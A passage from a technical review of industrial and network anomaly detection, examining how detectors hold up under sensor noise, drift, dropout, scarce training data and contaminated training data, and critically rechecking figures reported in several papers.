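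The noise experiment in *DAICS* fits this pattern. With clean data, the detector found 33 of the 36 attacks in SWaT. As the noise increased, recall fell and it found fewer attacks. Performance fell less on WADI, which *DAICS* attributes to SWaT having more short attacks. The average attack lengths give this explanation little support, since they are roughly ten minutes in SWaT, excluding one nine-hour attack, and about 11 minutes in WADI.

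The size of the noise may be part of the reason. *DAICS* gives the noise's standard deviation as 1 to 15, without units. If the noise is in each sensor's own units, a value of 15 would barely matter to a tank level measured in hundreds of millimetres, but it would be several times the range of one of WADI's flow meters, which reads between 0 and 2.3 cubic metres per hour in the training data. If the noise was added after the readings were rescaled to between 0 and 1, even the lowest standard deviation would equal a sensor's whole normal range.

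DAICS's design also gave it some protection. It checks the combined state of the pumps and valves against a list of normal combinations, and sensor noise does not affect that check. Its threshold also rises when recent prediction errors grow, which limits false alarms but also lowers recall.

An older convolutional network with a fixed threshold failed in the opposite way. It still found almost all the attacks, but its precision on noisy data averaged about 0.31. Attacks make up about 12% of the test data, so at that precision the network flagged at most 39% of the records, not most of them as *DAICS* states. It would still be useless in practice, because false alarms could have covered more than six hours of every day.

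F1 can stay high even when a detector misses short attacks. *DAICS* reports a separate test on clean SWaT data that suppressed every alarm lasting less than 20 seconds. The detector then found 28 attacks instead of 33, but F1 fell only from 0.889 to 0.877, because short attacks contain few of the readings that F1 counts.

### Noise in traffic features

A detector that monitors network traffic can also keep a respectable F1 while its detection of attacks collapses. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) tested features based on entropy, a measure of how varied something is. Attack tools often send packets of similar size at regular intervals, whereas people's traffic is more irregular. Bouke and colleagues estimated this variety from summary statistics for each connection, trained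 a gradient boosting classifier on clean data, and added Gaussian noise to the features only at test time.

In the table, noise is a percentage of each feature's standard deviation. F1 is averaged over normal traffic and attacks, weighted by how common each is.

| Dataset | F1: clean → 5% → 25% noise | Share of attacks caught: clean → 5% → 25% noise |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.978 → 0.891 → 0.813 | 98% → 84% → 74% |
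| CICIDS-2017 | 0.965 → 0.855 → 0.786 | 99% → 52% → 36% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.719 → 0.636 → 0.597 | 38% → 23% → 31% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.989 → 0.957 → 0.943 | 99% → 87% → 79% |

On CICIDS-2017, the weakest noise reduced weighted F1 by only 0.11, but the share of attacks the classifier missed rose from about 1% to nearly half. Weighted F1 stayed fairly high because most of the traffic was normal and the classifier still recognised it. Bouke and colleagues conclude that the features in this dataset and in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 depend on fine differences that even slight noise erases.

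The experiment is useful for testing how delicate the features are, but it models real network faults poorly. Packet counters do not produce Gaussian errors, and lost packets would change a connection's count, timing and size statistics together, whereas the experiment disturbed each feature separately.

### Why noise sometimes raises a score

Zhevnenko and colleagues found that TimesNet, a convolutional model built around repeating patterns, improved on SMD with moderate noise before its score declined. They suggest that the model averages the noise away, which could explain why noise did little harm but not why the score improved.

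A threshold that was already too high could explain it. Suppose normal readings have a mean of 0 and attack readings a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of readings are attacks. If the detector raises an alarm only above 5, it catches 16% of attack readings and F1 is 0.27. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes more attack readings over the threshold, so the detector catches 24% of them, with very few false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.39.

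The noisy sensor is still worse. With the best threshold for each, F1 would be 0.92 on the clean sensor and 0.74 on the noisy one. The noise only compensated for a threshold that was too high, and lowering it would have worked much better.

A very poor detector can also gain from noise by raising more alarms. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the classifier in the table above caught more attacks at 25% noise than at 5%, but its AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing. Some gains are due to chance, and Zhevnenko and colleagues generally treat F1 differences of up to 0.01 or 0.02 as statistically insignificant.

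### Simulated noise and real noise

Most of these tests use independent Gaussian noise, which may be easier to handle than what real sensors produce. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, tested a set of classical detectors that monitor one sensor at a time, such as running medians and charts of accumulated error. On simulated tanks and heated vessels, the detectors found 96.3% of 2,942 injected events and raised 0.22 false alarms an hour. With the same kinds of events injected into recorded signals from the SKAB water rig, they found 80.8% and raised 3.6 false alarms an hour. One difference was that the recordings contained real noise and background changes.

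The effect of noise depends on its kind as well as its strength. *Assessing the Influence of Sensor-Induced Noise on Machine-Learning-Based Changeover Detection* (Biju, Schmitt and Engelmann, 2024) added ten kinds of noise to data from a milling machine. A supervised classifier identified whether the machine was producing parts or being set up for a new product. Its accuracy stayed at about 98% until Gaussian noise exceeded an intensity of 20%. At an intensity of 80%, accuracy was 98.9% with uniform noise but only 77.5% with coloured noise, in which successive errors are related.

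These figures probably overstate how well a classifier would cope with a sensor that becomes noisy after training. Biju and colleagues added the noise to the training data as well, so the classifier could learn to allow for it. They also added no noise to five of the ten input variables, including the machine's program status and tool number.

### Drift that looks like a real change

A single sensor's readings may not contain enough information to tell drift from a real change. If a recorded level rises by one millimetre an hour, the tank may be filling or the sensor may be drifting. Klymenko proves that the two produce exactly the same distribution of readings, provided the rise is slow enough for the process to have caused it. A detector that uses only this channel therefore cannot separate them, however much data it trains on.

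The experiment matched the proof. The single-sensor method detected 207 drifts but attributed only two to the instrument. It classified 176 as process changes and one as data corruption, and left 28 undetermined. When it also received a separate measurement of how fast the process was changing, it correctly attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts. Models that read many channels can use such relationships between measurements, but only if another channel reflects the same process and isn't drifting too.

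Zhevnenko and colleagues applied their two multiplicative drifts, 1 + kt and 1 + k₀ log(k₁t), where t is counted from the start of each window. On SWaT, GBAD lost about 7% of its F1 under drift, and STGAT-MAD lost 5% to 6%. GDN again degraded badly. GANF fell only from 0.795 to 0.783 under logarithmic drift, but on SKAB and one of the nuclear plant datasets its score dropped towards zero under slight drift of the same kind.

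Zhevnenko and colleagues blame the collapse on the flow model's assumption that the data keeps the same distribution. That is plausible, but a score near zero is still strange, because drift should make readings look less probable and so cause more alarms. About half of the SKAB test readings are anomalous, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 of about 0.69 if each reading counted separately. Two failures could explain the score, and they would be very different for an operator. Either GANF stopped flagging the anomalies, or it raised a continuous alarm that earned no credit under SKAB's special scoring, which rewards detecting the moment of change within a 60-second tolerance.

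The simulated drift also differs from the slow drift of an ageing sensor. The formulas apply to standardised readings, in which zero is the channel's training mean. For a level sensor with a mean of 500 mm and a standard deviation of 50 mm, a drift factor of 1.4 turns a reading of 550 mm into 570 mm but leaves a reading of 500 mm unchanged. A constant offset of 20 mm would raise both readings by 20 mm. The simulated drift also restarts in every window, while a real sensor that drifts over months has almost the same error throughout a window.

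Logarithmic drift is even less gradual. With k₁ = 1 and a window of 60 readings, half of the total change happens by the eighth reading. A model may fail this test because of the rapid change at the start of each window, and it could still fail after a year of slow drift even if it passes.

### A small gain that made drift worse

Zhevnenko and colleagues also tried to make GANF faster by simplifying it. GANF learns a map of related sensors. One simplified version used a fixed map instead, and another replaced the normalizing flows with a plain Gaussian density. The table gives approximate F1 scores on SWaT.

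| Version | Clean data | Strongest logarithmic drift |
|---|---|---|
| Original GANF | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Fixed sensor map | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian density | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The version with the fixed map scored half a point to one point higher than the original on clean data, so it would have ranked higher on an ordinary benchmark. Under drift, it lost about eight times as much F1 as the original. The Gaussian version's F1 had already fallen to 0.70 at a fifth of the maximum drift.

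Zhevnenko and colleagues conclude that the learned map and the flows make GANF robust to drift. That conclusion holds only for SWaT, because the original model has both parts and still collapsed on SKAB. A safer conclusion is that a model change that shifts the score by less than one point on clean data can lower it by several points under drift.

### Failed sensors

To simulate failed sensors, Zhevnenko and colleagues set a random 10% of channels to zero after standardising the readings, so each failed sensor appeared to report its training average. For the level sensor above, that is a steady 500 mm. A raw reading of 0 mm would be ten standard deviations below the mean and would add 100 to the squared error if the model expected an average reading. The 500 mm reading adds about 1 if the model predicts the true level correctly. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that a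 detector can handle sensors that fail at zero volts or at the top of their range.

The benchmark paper recommends graph models for plants where sensors often drop out, because these models can use related sensors to make up for a missing one. It gives little direct evidence for this, since its only detailed scores with 10% of sensors removed are for TimesNet and MLPREC, a simple autoencoder, and neither uses a graph. When Zhevnenko and colleagues zeroed one channel at a time on SWaT, the scores for GDN and GANF barely changed, while GBAD's fell slightly for a few channels.

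*Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) offers more direct support. Its detector for water distribution networks kept an F1 of 0.965 with 10% of sensors masked at random, compared with roughly 0.98 with all sensors working. The paper reports that methods without a graph declined sharply. Random masking is a fairly easy test for a graph model, because most failed sensors still have working neighbours. A power failure across a whole section of the network would disable those neighbours too.

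Removing a sensor can improve detection. Zhevnenko and colleagues report that zeroing one "toxic" channel in the turbogenerator data raised GBAD's F1 from about 0.38 to 0.58. They probably meant the steam-turbine data, because their results table lists GBAD's clean F1 as 0.384 on the steam turbine and 0.920 on the turbogenerator. Two other results that the text assigns to the turbogenerator, a starting score of 0.407 for Anomaly Transformer and about 0.20 for TimesNet, also match the steam-turbine column.

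If so, the gain rests on very little data. The steam-turbine recording covers 28 hours at one reading a minute, and only about 0.9% of it, roughly 15 minutes, is anomalous. The turbine has 70 channels, and the figure appears to be the best result from zeroing them one by one. A plant could not choose the channel that way without labelled faults, and zeroing the same channel might not help with the next fault. Checking sensors before training is still sensible, but a plant should not expect a gain of 0.20 from it.

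### Several disturbances at once

Real faults often overlap. Zhevnenko and colleagues conclude that drift and dropout together did about as much harm as the worse of the two alone, rather than the sum of both. Their example scores come from SMD, where TimesNet fell from 0.720 to 0.711 and MLPREC rose from 0.701 to 0.707. Both changes are too small to matter, and when neither disturbance does noticeable harm, the experiment cannot show whether their harms add together.

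Park and Min (2025), in *Robustness and Performance Comparison of Generative AI Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that mixed disturbances were worse for detectors than single ones. They trained three neural detectors, USAD and the transformer-based Anomaly Transformer and TranAD, on clean data from three SMD servers. They then added Gaussian noise, spikes, missing blocks, stuck values, drift and two mixtures of these to the test data, each at three strengths.

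Gaussian noise and drift did little harm on SMD, where F1 stayed between about 0.21 and 0.25 even at the highest strength. Strong spikes reduced the F1 of Anomaly Transformer and TranAD to below 0.10 and their AUROC to about 0.55, close to guessing, while USAD still had an F1 of 0.21. Spikes do so much damage partly because each one affects many decisions. When windows of 50 readings move forward one reading at a time, a single spike appears in 50 windows.

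These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Zhevnenko and colleagues, because Park and Min compared the mixtures with the average single disturbance, not the worst one. A mixture that contains spikes would be worse than that average even if the other disturbances added nothing. Their mixture of overlapping disturbances produced a pattern much like that of spikes alone.

Park and Min's headline figures need more caution. They report that USAD lost an average of 72% of its F1 on SMD across the single disturbances. But its clean F1 was at most 0.25, and it stayed at about 0.21 or higher under noise, drift and spikes, so the average loss could not have exceeded about 50%, even if USAD had scored zero under the other two disturbances. The paper also describes USAD as both the most vulnerable detector and the most robust. The choice of threshold may explain some of these inconsistencies,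 since one method of setting it gave Anomaly Transformer a clean F1 of 0.325 on SMD, while the other two gave 0.16 or less.

The SWaT results are even less useful for choosing a detector. Park and Min applied the models trained on server data directly to the water plant's data, after cutting its 51 channels to 38 to fit the models. On clean data, F1 was below 0.12, about half what a detector that always raises an alarm would score. The reported losses of up to 84% on SWaT therefore describe detectors that did not work there even without added disturbances.

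## How much clean training data does a detector need?

Most experiments described so far gave the detector days of normal readings or many thousands of records. Many plants have much less data, and some of it may be contaminated.

### Why clean data runs short

*ArcAD* (2026), a paper on visual inspection in factories, uses the term "cold start" for a new production line that has supplied few examples of normal products and even fewer of defects. If engineers enlarge a tank or replace a valve in an established plant, the old recordings are still clean, but they no longer show how the plant behaves.

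Labelled examples of faults are even scarcer. *Towards Robust and Transferable IIoT Sensor based Anomaly Classification using Artificial Intelligence* (Kemnitz, Bierweiler and colleagues, 2021) points out that recording a machine under faulty conditions is slow and expensive, and can wear out or destroy the machine.

Data preparation then removes some of the recorded data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) discards the first six hours of SWaT's normal recording, when the plant was starting up. It also leaves out the chemical analysers, whose baselines shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) drops the first 2% of the normal recording, reserves the last 20% for testing and downsamples the rest by a factor of ten, which leaves about 39,000 of roughly 497,000 normal rows for training.

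### Rows and coverage

Keeping only one reading in ten does little harm, because a water tank hardly changes in ten seconds. Removing the start-up period may do more harm, since a detector trained without it will probably raise an alarm the next time the plant starts. Coverage, the variety of operating conditions in the training data, matters more here than the number of readings.

A long recording can still miss much of a system's normal behaviour. According to *DAICS*, SWaT's normal data contains only 146 combinations of pump and valve states, compared with 2,001 in WADI. One standby pump stayed in a single state throughout the SWaT training data but changed state during normal operation in the test data. A conductivity sensor read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data, but between 168 and 267 in the test data. Sampling the same training week ten times a second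 would have added millions of rows without capturing either change.

The length of the recording matters more than the sampling rate. If a legitimate event happens at random about once a week, a one-week recording has a 37% chance of missing it, and a three-week recording has a 5% chance.

In *Anomaly Detection through Transfer Learning in Agriculture and Manufacturing IoT Systems*, Abdallah, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to distinguish normal operation, near-failure and failure in an electric motor. The training data for one motor speed contained about 480,000 vibration values, but these came from only 50 one-second recordings on three axes. A network trained at 300 revolutions per minute was 95.2% accurate at that speed but only 45.1% accurate at 600.

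Training on ten speeds raised average accuracy to 69.5%, from 56% to 68% for the single-speed networks, but lowered accuracy at 300 revolutions per minute to 62.6%. The combined training set was also about ten times larger, so the wider range of speeds may not explain all of the average gain.

### How much traffic data is enough?

In *Impact of Training Set Size on Resource Usage of Machine Learning Models*, Asulba, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) trained four detectors only on normal network connections, using between 100,000 and 600,000 of them. They also tested versions from earlier work trained on 4,000. One detector, the elliptic envelope, fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution and flags connections far from its centre. The test data contained 375,031 normal connections and an equal number of attacks.

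| Detector | Accuracy: 4,000 → 100,000 → 600,000 connections | Time to classify one connection: 100,000 → 600,000 | Model size: 100,000 → 600,000 | Little or no gain beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 98.8% → 98.8% → 98.9% | 7 → 41 µs | 40 → 261 kB | 4,000 |
| Elliptic envelope | 93.7% → 97.9% → 97.6% | 0.8 → 0.8 µs | 1 → 6.7 MB | 100,000 |
| Isolation forest | 88.2% → 98.6% → 98.5% | 3.5 → 3.6 µs | 252 → 491 kB | 100,000 |
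| Local outlier factor | 50.2% → 90.0% → 100% | 142 → 1,109 µs | 37 → 260 MB | 500,000 |

Asulba and colleagues did not test training set sizes between 4,000 and 100,000, so the elliptic envelope and the isolation forest may have stopped improving well before 100,000.

A looser threshold, rather than more training data, could explain much of the isolation forest's early improvement. Trained on 4,000 connections, it raised false alarms on 0.05% of normal traffic and caught 76.5% of attacks. Trained on 100,000, it raised false alarms on 1% and caught 98.3%. But the two versions had different settings, and the later one treated 1% of its training data as outliers, which matches its false-alarm rate at every training-set size.

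The local outlier factor did need more data. Its false-alarm rate fell from 19.7% with 100,000 connections to 0.02% with 500,000. In these runs it used only one neighbour, so it needed a training example close to almost every kind of normal connection. Using one neighbour also means that a single near-copy of an attack in the training data could hide that attack.

A real network may need more training data than these sizes suggest. Much of the normal traffic came from different recordings than the attacks, so a detector could partly succeed by recognising which network a connection came from.

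### Learning curves on process data

Few studies plot a detector's performance against the amount of process data it trains on. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) does so for four detectors trained only on normal data, using SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, another water-distribution dataset. MinMax raises an alarm when a sensor leaves its training range by more than a set margin. Invariant learns rules that always hold in the training data, such as a tank's level rising when its inlet valve is open. TABOR models the timing of each sensor's rises and falls, among other things, and Seq2SeqNN is a forecasting network.

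On SWaT and BATADAL, all four detectors came close to their own best performance with about half the training data, which for SWaT is roughly three days. On WADI, Invariant and Seq2SeqNN were still improving as the training data approached the full 14 days, so they might have benefited from a longer recording. The amount needed therefore depends on both the plant and the detector.

Performance often fell suddenly as Wolsing and colleagues removed training data, which suggests that losing one particular event mattered more than losing rows in general. They suggest that MinMax and Invariant may have stopped detecting SWaT's very long attack, which would lower F1 sharply. But removing data can only narrow the range MinMax records for each sensor, so with the same margin it would flag everything it flagged before, and possibly more. Its F1 more likely fell because losing an extreme but normal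 reading led to more false alarms.

The curves are also somewhat optimistic, because Wolsing and colleagues used the settings that gave the best F1 on labelled attacks. A plant with little data would rarely have labelled attacks for tuning.

*Do Deep Neural Networks Contribute to Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2022) compared the average precision (a metric closely related to AUPRC) of sixteen methods after cutting the SWaT and WADI training sets to 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of their original size. The scores of older statistical methods changed little with the size of the training set. On SWaT, PCA and two other such methods beat every neural network when half the data or less remained, and neural networks generally did better only when more remained.

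The smaller training sets kept the most recent rows, which probably helped the detectors trained on them because those rows were closest in time to the test data. Even so, PCA is a sensible first choice for a plant with a short recording of doubtful quality. It was also among the most stable detectors when Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the SWaT data.

Supervised classifiers need examples of attacks as well as normal data, and a plant can hardly stage thousands of attacks on itself to collect them. On recordings from a miniature gas pipeline, Wolsing and colleagues' random forest caught 98.7% of attack records after training on 48,049 attack examples, but only about 44% after training on 5,000. The number needed varied greatly by attack. Three examples were enough for an attack that used a command absent from normal traffic, whereas recall for one that falsified sensor readings kept rising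 with more examples.

### Updating after a change

DAICS tries to avoid full retraining when normal operation changes. A technician marks an alarm as false, and the system updates itself as follows.

1. If an unfamiliar combination of pump and valve states caused the alarm, DAICS adds the combination to its list of normal ones.
2. If sensor readings caused it, DAICS retrains only the final layers of the network for that group of sensors. It uses 32 recent samples and makes 100 passes over them, which takes about 0.4 seconds on SWaT and 0.8 seconds on WADI.

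| Dataset | F1 without updates | F1 with updates | False alarms without updates | False alarms with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.777 | 0.889 | 1,251 | 645 |
| WADI | 0.562 | 0.804 | 684 | 226 |

The updates still require frequent intervention, averaging 6.6 times an hour on SWaT and 5.3 on WADI. Ignoring alarms shorter than five seconds reduced the SWaT average to about two an hour without missing any more attacks.

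The method depends on the technician recognising false alarms. If the technician dismisses a real attack, DAICS trains on it as normal operation, and a batch of 32 samples contains little else to counteract the mistake. *iADCPS* (2025), a later method for plants that change over time, uses 1,000 normal data points for its update.

### Borrowing from other machines and networks

Kemnitz and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one centrifugal pump would work on others of the same type. They recorded vibration under three healthy conditions and three faulty ones. Average accuracy was 97.8% when training and test data came from the same series of measurements, but fell to 82.9% on other pumps or on the same pump after events such as reassembly. Correcting for the sensor's orientation and averaging successive predictions raised the lower figure to 90.8%, though averaging also delays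 the response to a new fault.

Adding data from a second pump raised accuracy on other pumps from 80.0% to 87.9%, but accuracy on the original pump barely changed, from 87.3% to 87.9%. If the number of rows had been the main limit, the original pump should have benefited too, so the gain probably came from the greater variety of the data.

Transfer can also work between sensor types. Abdallah and colleagues trained a network on data from a $1,305 vibration sensor that took 3,200 readings a second, then applied it to an $8 sensor that took ten. The transferred network was 71.7% accurate, compared with 64.2% for a network trained on the cheap sensor's own 2,000 samples. However, training on the cheap sensor's data from all motor speeds, plus some interpolated samples, improved accuracy by 9 percentage points over ordinary training. Broader data from the cheap sensor may therefore have helped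 as much as transfer from the expensive one.

Moving a classifier between networks is harder. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small classifiers on Edge-IIoTset, and each had an F1 of about 0.97 there. F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, which contains traffic from 104 IoT devices, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial testbed. Attacks make up 7.3% of the WUSTL test data, so labeling everything an attack would have given an F1 of 0.14.

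They then gave each classifier some labelled Gotham traffic.

| Classifier | F1 before adaptation | F1 after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.170 | 0.638 with 14,805 records, no gain with fewer |
| Small LSTM | about 0.28 | 0.585 with 2,961 records, 0.429 with 14,805 |
| Small feed-forward network | 0.264 | 0.289 with 14,805 records |
| Small convolutional network | about 0.19 | no gain |

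The update method may explain part of the difference. Hakim and colleagues retrained the tree on all its original data plus the new records, but trained the neural networks further on the new records alone. The experiment is described as few-shot learning, but the best result needed almost 15,000 labelled records, more than a new site is likely to have.

Some recent detectors start from foundation models already trained on large collections of time series. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) adapts such models using a few normal samples. With five samples, it came close to its best performance on every dataset tested, and one to three were often enough for simple single-channel data. *TimeRadar* (2026), another foundation model, outperformed the best conventionally trained detector in its comparison after training on only part of the target data. Five samples may capture a simple repeating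 pattern but are unlikely to include every normal operating state of a plant.

### Extra measurements during training

A plant may have useful data during training that its detector won't receive once deployed. *A Process-Informed Approach to Network Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control System* (Pordelkhaki, 2025) trained supervised classifiers on SWaT's network traffic and process readings, then tested them on traffic alone. One method, SVM+, uses the process readings, called privileged information, to estimate which training examples are hard to classify.

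With 9,424 records and a single type of attack, SVM+ had an F1 of 73.5%, while six ordinary classifiers scored between 60.3% and 64.5%. With five attacks, SVM+ scored 75.1%, barely above a nearest-neighbour classifier's 74.5%.

The five-attack result is hard to trust. The reported accuracy of 69.2%, precision of 93.5% and recall of 62.8% are consistent only if about 74% of the test records were attacks, but Pordelkhaki describes the data as evenly balanced. At that proportion, flagging every record as an attack would give an F1 of 85%.

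Another method, distillation, trains one network on process readings and uses its outputs to guide a second network that receives only traffic. With five attacks, it raised a neural network's precision from 44.8% to 94.8% but lowered recall from 70.9% to 45.8%, so there were fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Both methods need traffic and process records that match in time, so they suit a plant with rich training data better than one that has just opened.

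### When is slightly contaminated data worth keeping?

Discarding doubtful data makes the training set cleaner but smaller. The earlier one-channel detector, with a correct threshold of 3 and attack readings centred on 6, illustrates this trade-off.

Suppose a plant has 10,000 rows of training data, and ten rows from an unnoticed attack raise the threshold to 3.06. If the engineer keeps only 500 rows known to be clean, the threshold is about right on average, but chance typically moves it by 0.11 in either direction, so keeping all the data is better. If the plant has only 500 rows in total, the same ten bad rows raise the threshold to 4.04. Keeping just 100 clean rows would be better in that case, with a typical error of 0.23.

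The calculation treats rows as independent. Readings from neighbouring seconds in a real plant are very similar, so a small sample from one short period would give a larger error than calculated.

Adding clean data does not reduce the effect of contamination for every detector. A few near-copies of an attack in the training data can mislead a nearest-neighbour detector, however many normal rows surround them, so for this detector removing a suspected attack matters more than keeping a large training set. Experiments that raise the contamination ratio by removing normal rows change both the quantity and the purity of the training data, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

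Automatic cleaning can also remove legitimate operating states from the training data. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports accurate detection from as few as ten normal images. When the training images included anomalies, discarding the half furthest from their neighbours improved the results. In a plant, the same rule could discard start-ups, shutdowns and standby-pump operation along with attacks, because all of them are rare. Before deleting a suspicious period, an engineer should therefore check whether it contains the only example of a legitimate state.

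## Which training methods limit the harm of contaminated data?

A plant that cannot label its archived sensor data cannot remove the attacks and faults hidden in it. Contamination-resistant training leaves these unlabelled and tries to reduce how much they influence a detector meant to learn only normal behaviour. This is difficult because finding the bad rows requires a detector, and the only data available to train that detector contains them.

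### Removing suspicious rows

The simplest approach is to train a detector, drop the training rows with the highest anomaly scores and train again. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rows are bad and an engineer drops the 100 with the highest scores. If 40 of the dropped rows are bad, 10 bad rows remain among 900 (1.1%), and 60 good rows are lost. If only 10 of the dropped rows are bad, 4.4% of the remaining data is bad and 90 good rows are lost. This is little better than dropping 100 rows at random, which would leave about 5% bad. The good rows lost may include rare but legitimate states such as start-ups.

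How well cleaning the training data works depends on how accurately the first detector ranks the rows from normal to anomalous. A nearest-neighbour detector would fail to remove any attack whose rows have many near-copies in the data. Plant operators might get better results by cleaning the data with a detector that contamination affects less, such as PCA, and then training a more sensitive detector on the remaining rows.

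Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, use several models to choose the rows. Their method, SRR, works as follows.

1. Divide the training rows at random into separate groups, usually five, and fit a simple model of normal data to each group.
2. Score every row with all five models. Each model flags a set percentage of rows, those with the highest scores.
3. Set aside every row that at least one model flags.
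4. Use the remaining rows to update the neural network that converts raw data into features. Then return to step 1 with the full dataset, so that a row set aside early can come back.
5. When the network stops improving, clean the data once more and train the final detector on the remaining rows.

SRR excludes a row if any of its five models flags it, so if each model flags 10% of the rows, SRR excludes between 10% and 50% of them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 6% contamination, this rule gave an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.893 when a majority of the models had to flag a row. Combining five models without removing any data scored 0.862, and the undefended detector scored 0.855, so most of the gain came from the removal.

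When SRR caught 80% of the anomalies in that test, only 28% of the images it removed were anomalies. These figures imply that it lowered the contamination ratio from 6% to about 1.4% but discarded 13% of the normal images. That is a good trade with thousands of similar images, but perhaps not with a short plant recording.

SRR also needs a removal percentage. Yoon and colleagues recommend one to two times the true contamination ratio and mostly used twice in their experiments, but a plant would not know the true ratio. They also tested estimating it with Otsu's method, which divides the scores into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. On a medical dataset with 1.5% contamination, F1 rose from 0.506 without SRR to 0.623 with the estimated ratio and 0.639 with the true one. However, Otsu's method divides the scores even when the data is clean.

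These tests used images and tables of separate records, not sensor streams. The random division in step 1 could be a weakness on a stream, because each of the five groups would contain about 312 rows of an average SWaT attack and all five models would learn from it.

### Comparing a row's error with and without it

*A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber, 2023) avoids this by dividing the recording into overlapping stretches of time. In one experiment, its method, USDR, trained 20 models, each on a continuous 20% of the recording. Each row was therefore used to train four models and held out from the other sixteen.

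USDR first standardises the errors of each model j. It subtracts the mean error on the model's own training data, μⱼ, and divides by the standard deviation, σⱼ:

rᵢⱼ = (|yᵢ − ŷᵢⱼ| − μⱼ)/σⱼ

Here yᵢ is the true value for row i and ŷᵢⱼ is the value that model j predicts or reconstructs. The row's score is its average r across the models that did not train on it, minus its average r across the models that did.

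A faulty row might average 6 when left out of training and 1 when included, which gives a score of 5. An ordinary row has many similar rows elsewhere in the recording, so leaving it out changes little and its score stays near zero. Faults in training data are normally hidden because the model learns them, and USDR uses how well the model learns a row to find them.

The comparison fails if the same fault recurs throughout the recording, because every model then trains on an example of it. It also does not distinguish a fault from a legitimate event that happened only once.

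Ulmer and colleagues tested USDR on sound recordings of factory machines, joined to simulate each machine running normally, breaking down and being repaired. The table compares the average precision of ordinary training on all the data, USDR, and training on normal data only, at the middle of three levels of background noise.

| Machine | Share of data faulty | PCA: all data → USDR → normal only | Autoencoder: all data → USDR → normal only |
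|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 29% | 0.75 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.83 → 0.83 |
| Pump | 12% | 0.71 → 0.99 → 0.84 | 0.65 → 0.91 → 0.83 |
| Slide rail | 25% | 0.60 → 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.88 → 0.96 → 0.99 |
| Valve | 11% | 0.20 → 0.47 → 0.24 | 0.56 → 0.70 → 0.71 |

With PCA, USDR even outperformed training on normal data. That is possible because the figures measure how well each method finds the faults in the training data, and USDR's models had trained on those faults. Ulmer and colleagues did not retrain a detector on the cleaned data and test it on new faults. They averaged each score with neighbouring scores, which helps when the faulty recordings form long blocks, as they did here.

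Only about 20% of the data from simulated aircraft engines that wear out gradually was fully normal. USDR reduced the PCA score's typical error as a measure of engine health to 0.04–0.07, from 0.33–0.38 with ordinary training. Averaging the errors of all 20 models did equally well, so for gradual wear the benefit seems to come from training on short stretches of data, not from the comparison.

### Giving suspicious rows less weight

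WIRACAD, which Donné and others proposed in 2025, gives every training row a weight rather than either keeping or deleting it. It trains autoencoders in several rounds and lowers the weight of rows that remain hard to reconstruct.

In the earlier autoencoder example, attack rows made up 1% of the data but accounted for 27% of the total squared error. If each had a weight of 0.1, they would account for only 3.5%, so learning to reconstruct them would reduce the total error only slightly. A legitimate start-up given the same low weight would still have some influence on training. But if the first autoencoder has already learned to reconstruct an attack, the attack rows have low error and keep their full weight.

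Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *CLEANet*, base the weights on how closely each window of readings resembles its nearest neighbours. Windows with few close neighbours are supposed to count less. The paper gives the weight as

w = 1/(1 + exp(α(C − τ)))

where C is the window's average similarity to its neighbours, τ is a cutoff and α sets how sharply the weight changes. As printed, the formula does the opposite of what the paper describes. With α = 10 and τ = 0.5, a typical window with C = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.02, and an isolated one with C = 0.2 gets 0.95. This is probably a misprint, since the paper also describes a high C as a sign of a sparse neighbourhood. Even the intended version could miss a long, steady attack, whose windows closely resemble one another.

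CLEANet also clusters similar windows and trains the network to give windows in the same cluster similar representations and windows in distant clusters different ones. The network has only about 6,000 parameters, which leaves it less capacity to memorise anomalies.

Zhang and colleagues tested CLEANet on SWaT, two server datasets and two spacecraft datasets, using the training data as supplied. CLEANet's average F1 was 0.611, 9% higher than the 0.561 of USAD, the best of the ten other methods tested. The paper's headline gain of 73% is over the average of all ten, including one whose F1 never reached 0.02.

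Removing the clustering step lowered the method's average F1 to 0.597, and removing the weights as well lowered it to 0.573. The small network alone was therefore slightly better than USAD, and the two defences added 0.038 to its F1. When Zhang and colleagues added the same defences to USAD and two other detectors, F1 rose by between 0.01 and 0.06 on SWaT and PSM.

The experiment did not vary the amount of contamination, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from resisting contamination. The weights and the clustering might also have helped on clean data. Unlike many other defences, the method adds work only during training, so it does not slow the detector in service.

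### Robust losses for smart meters

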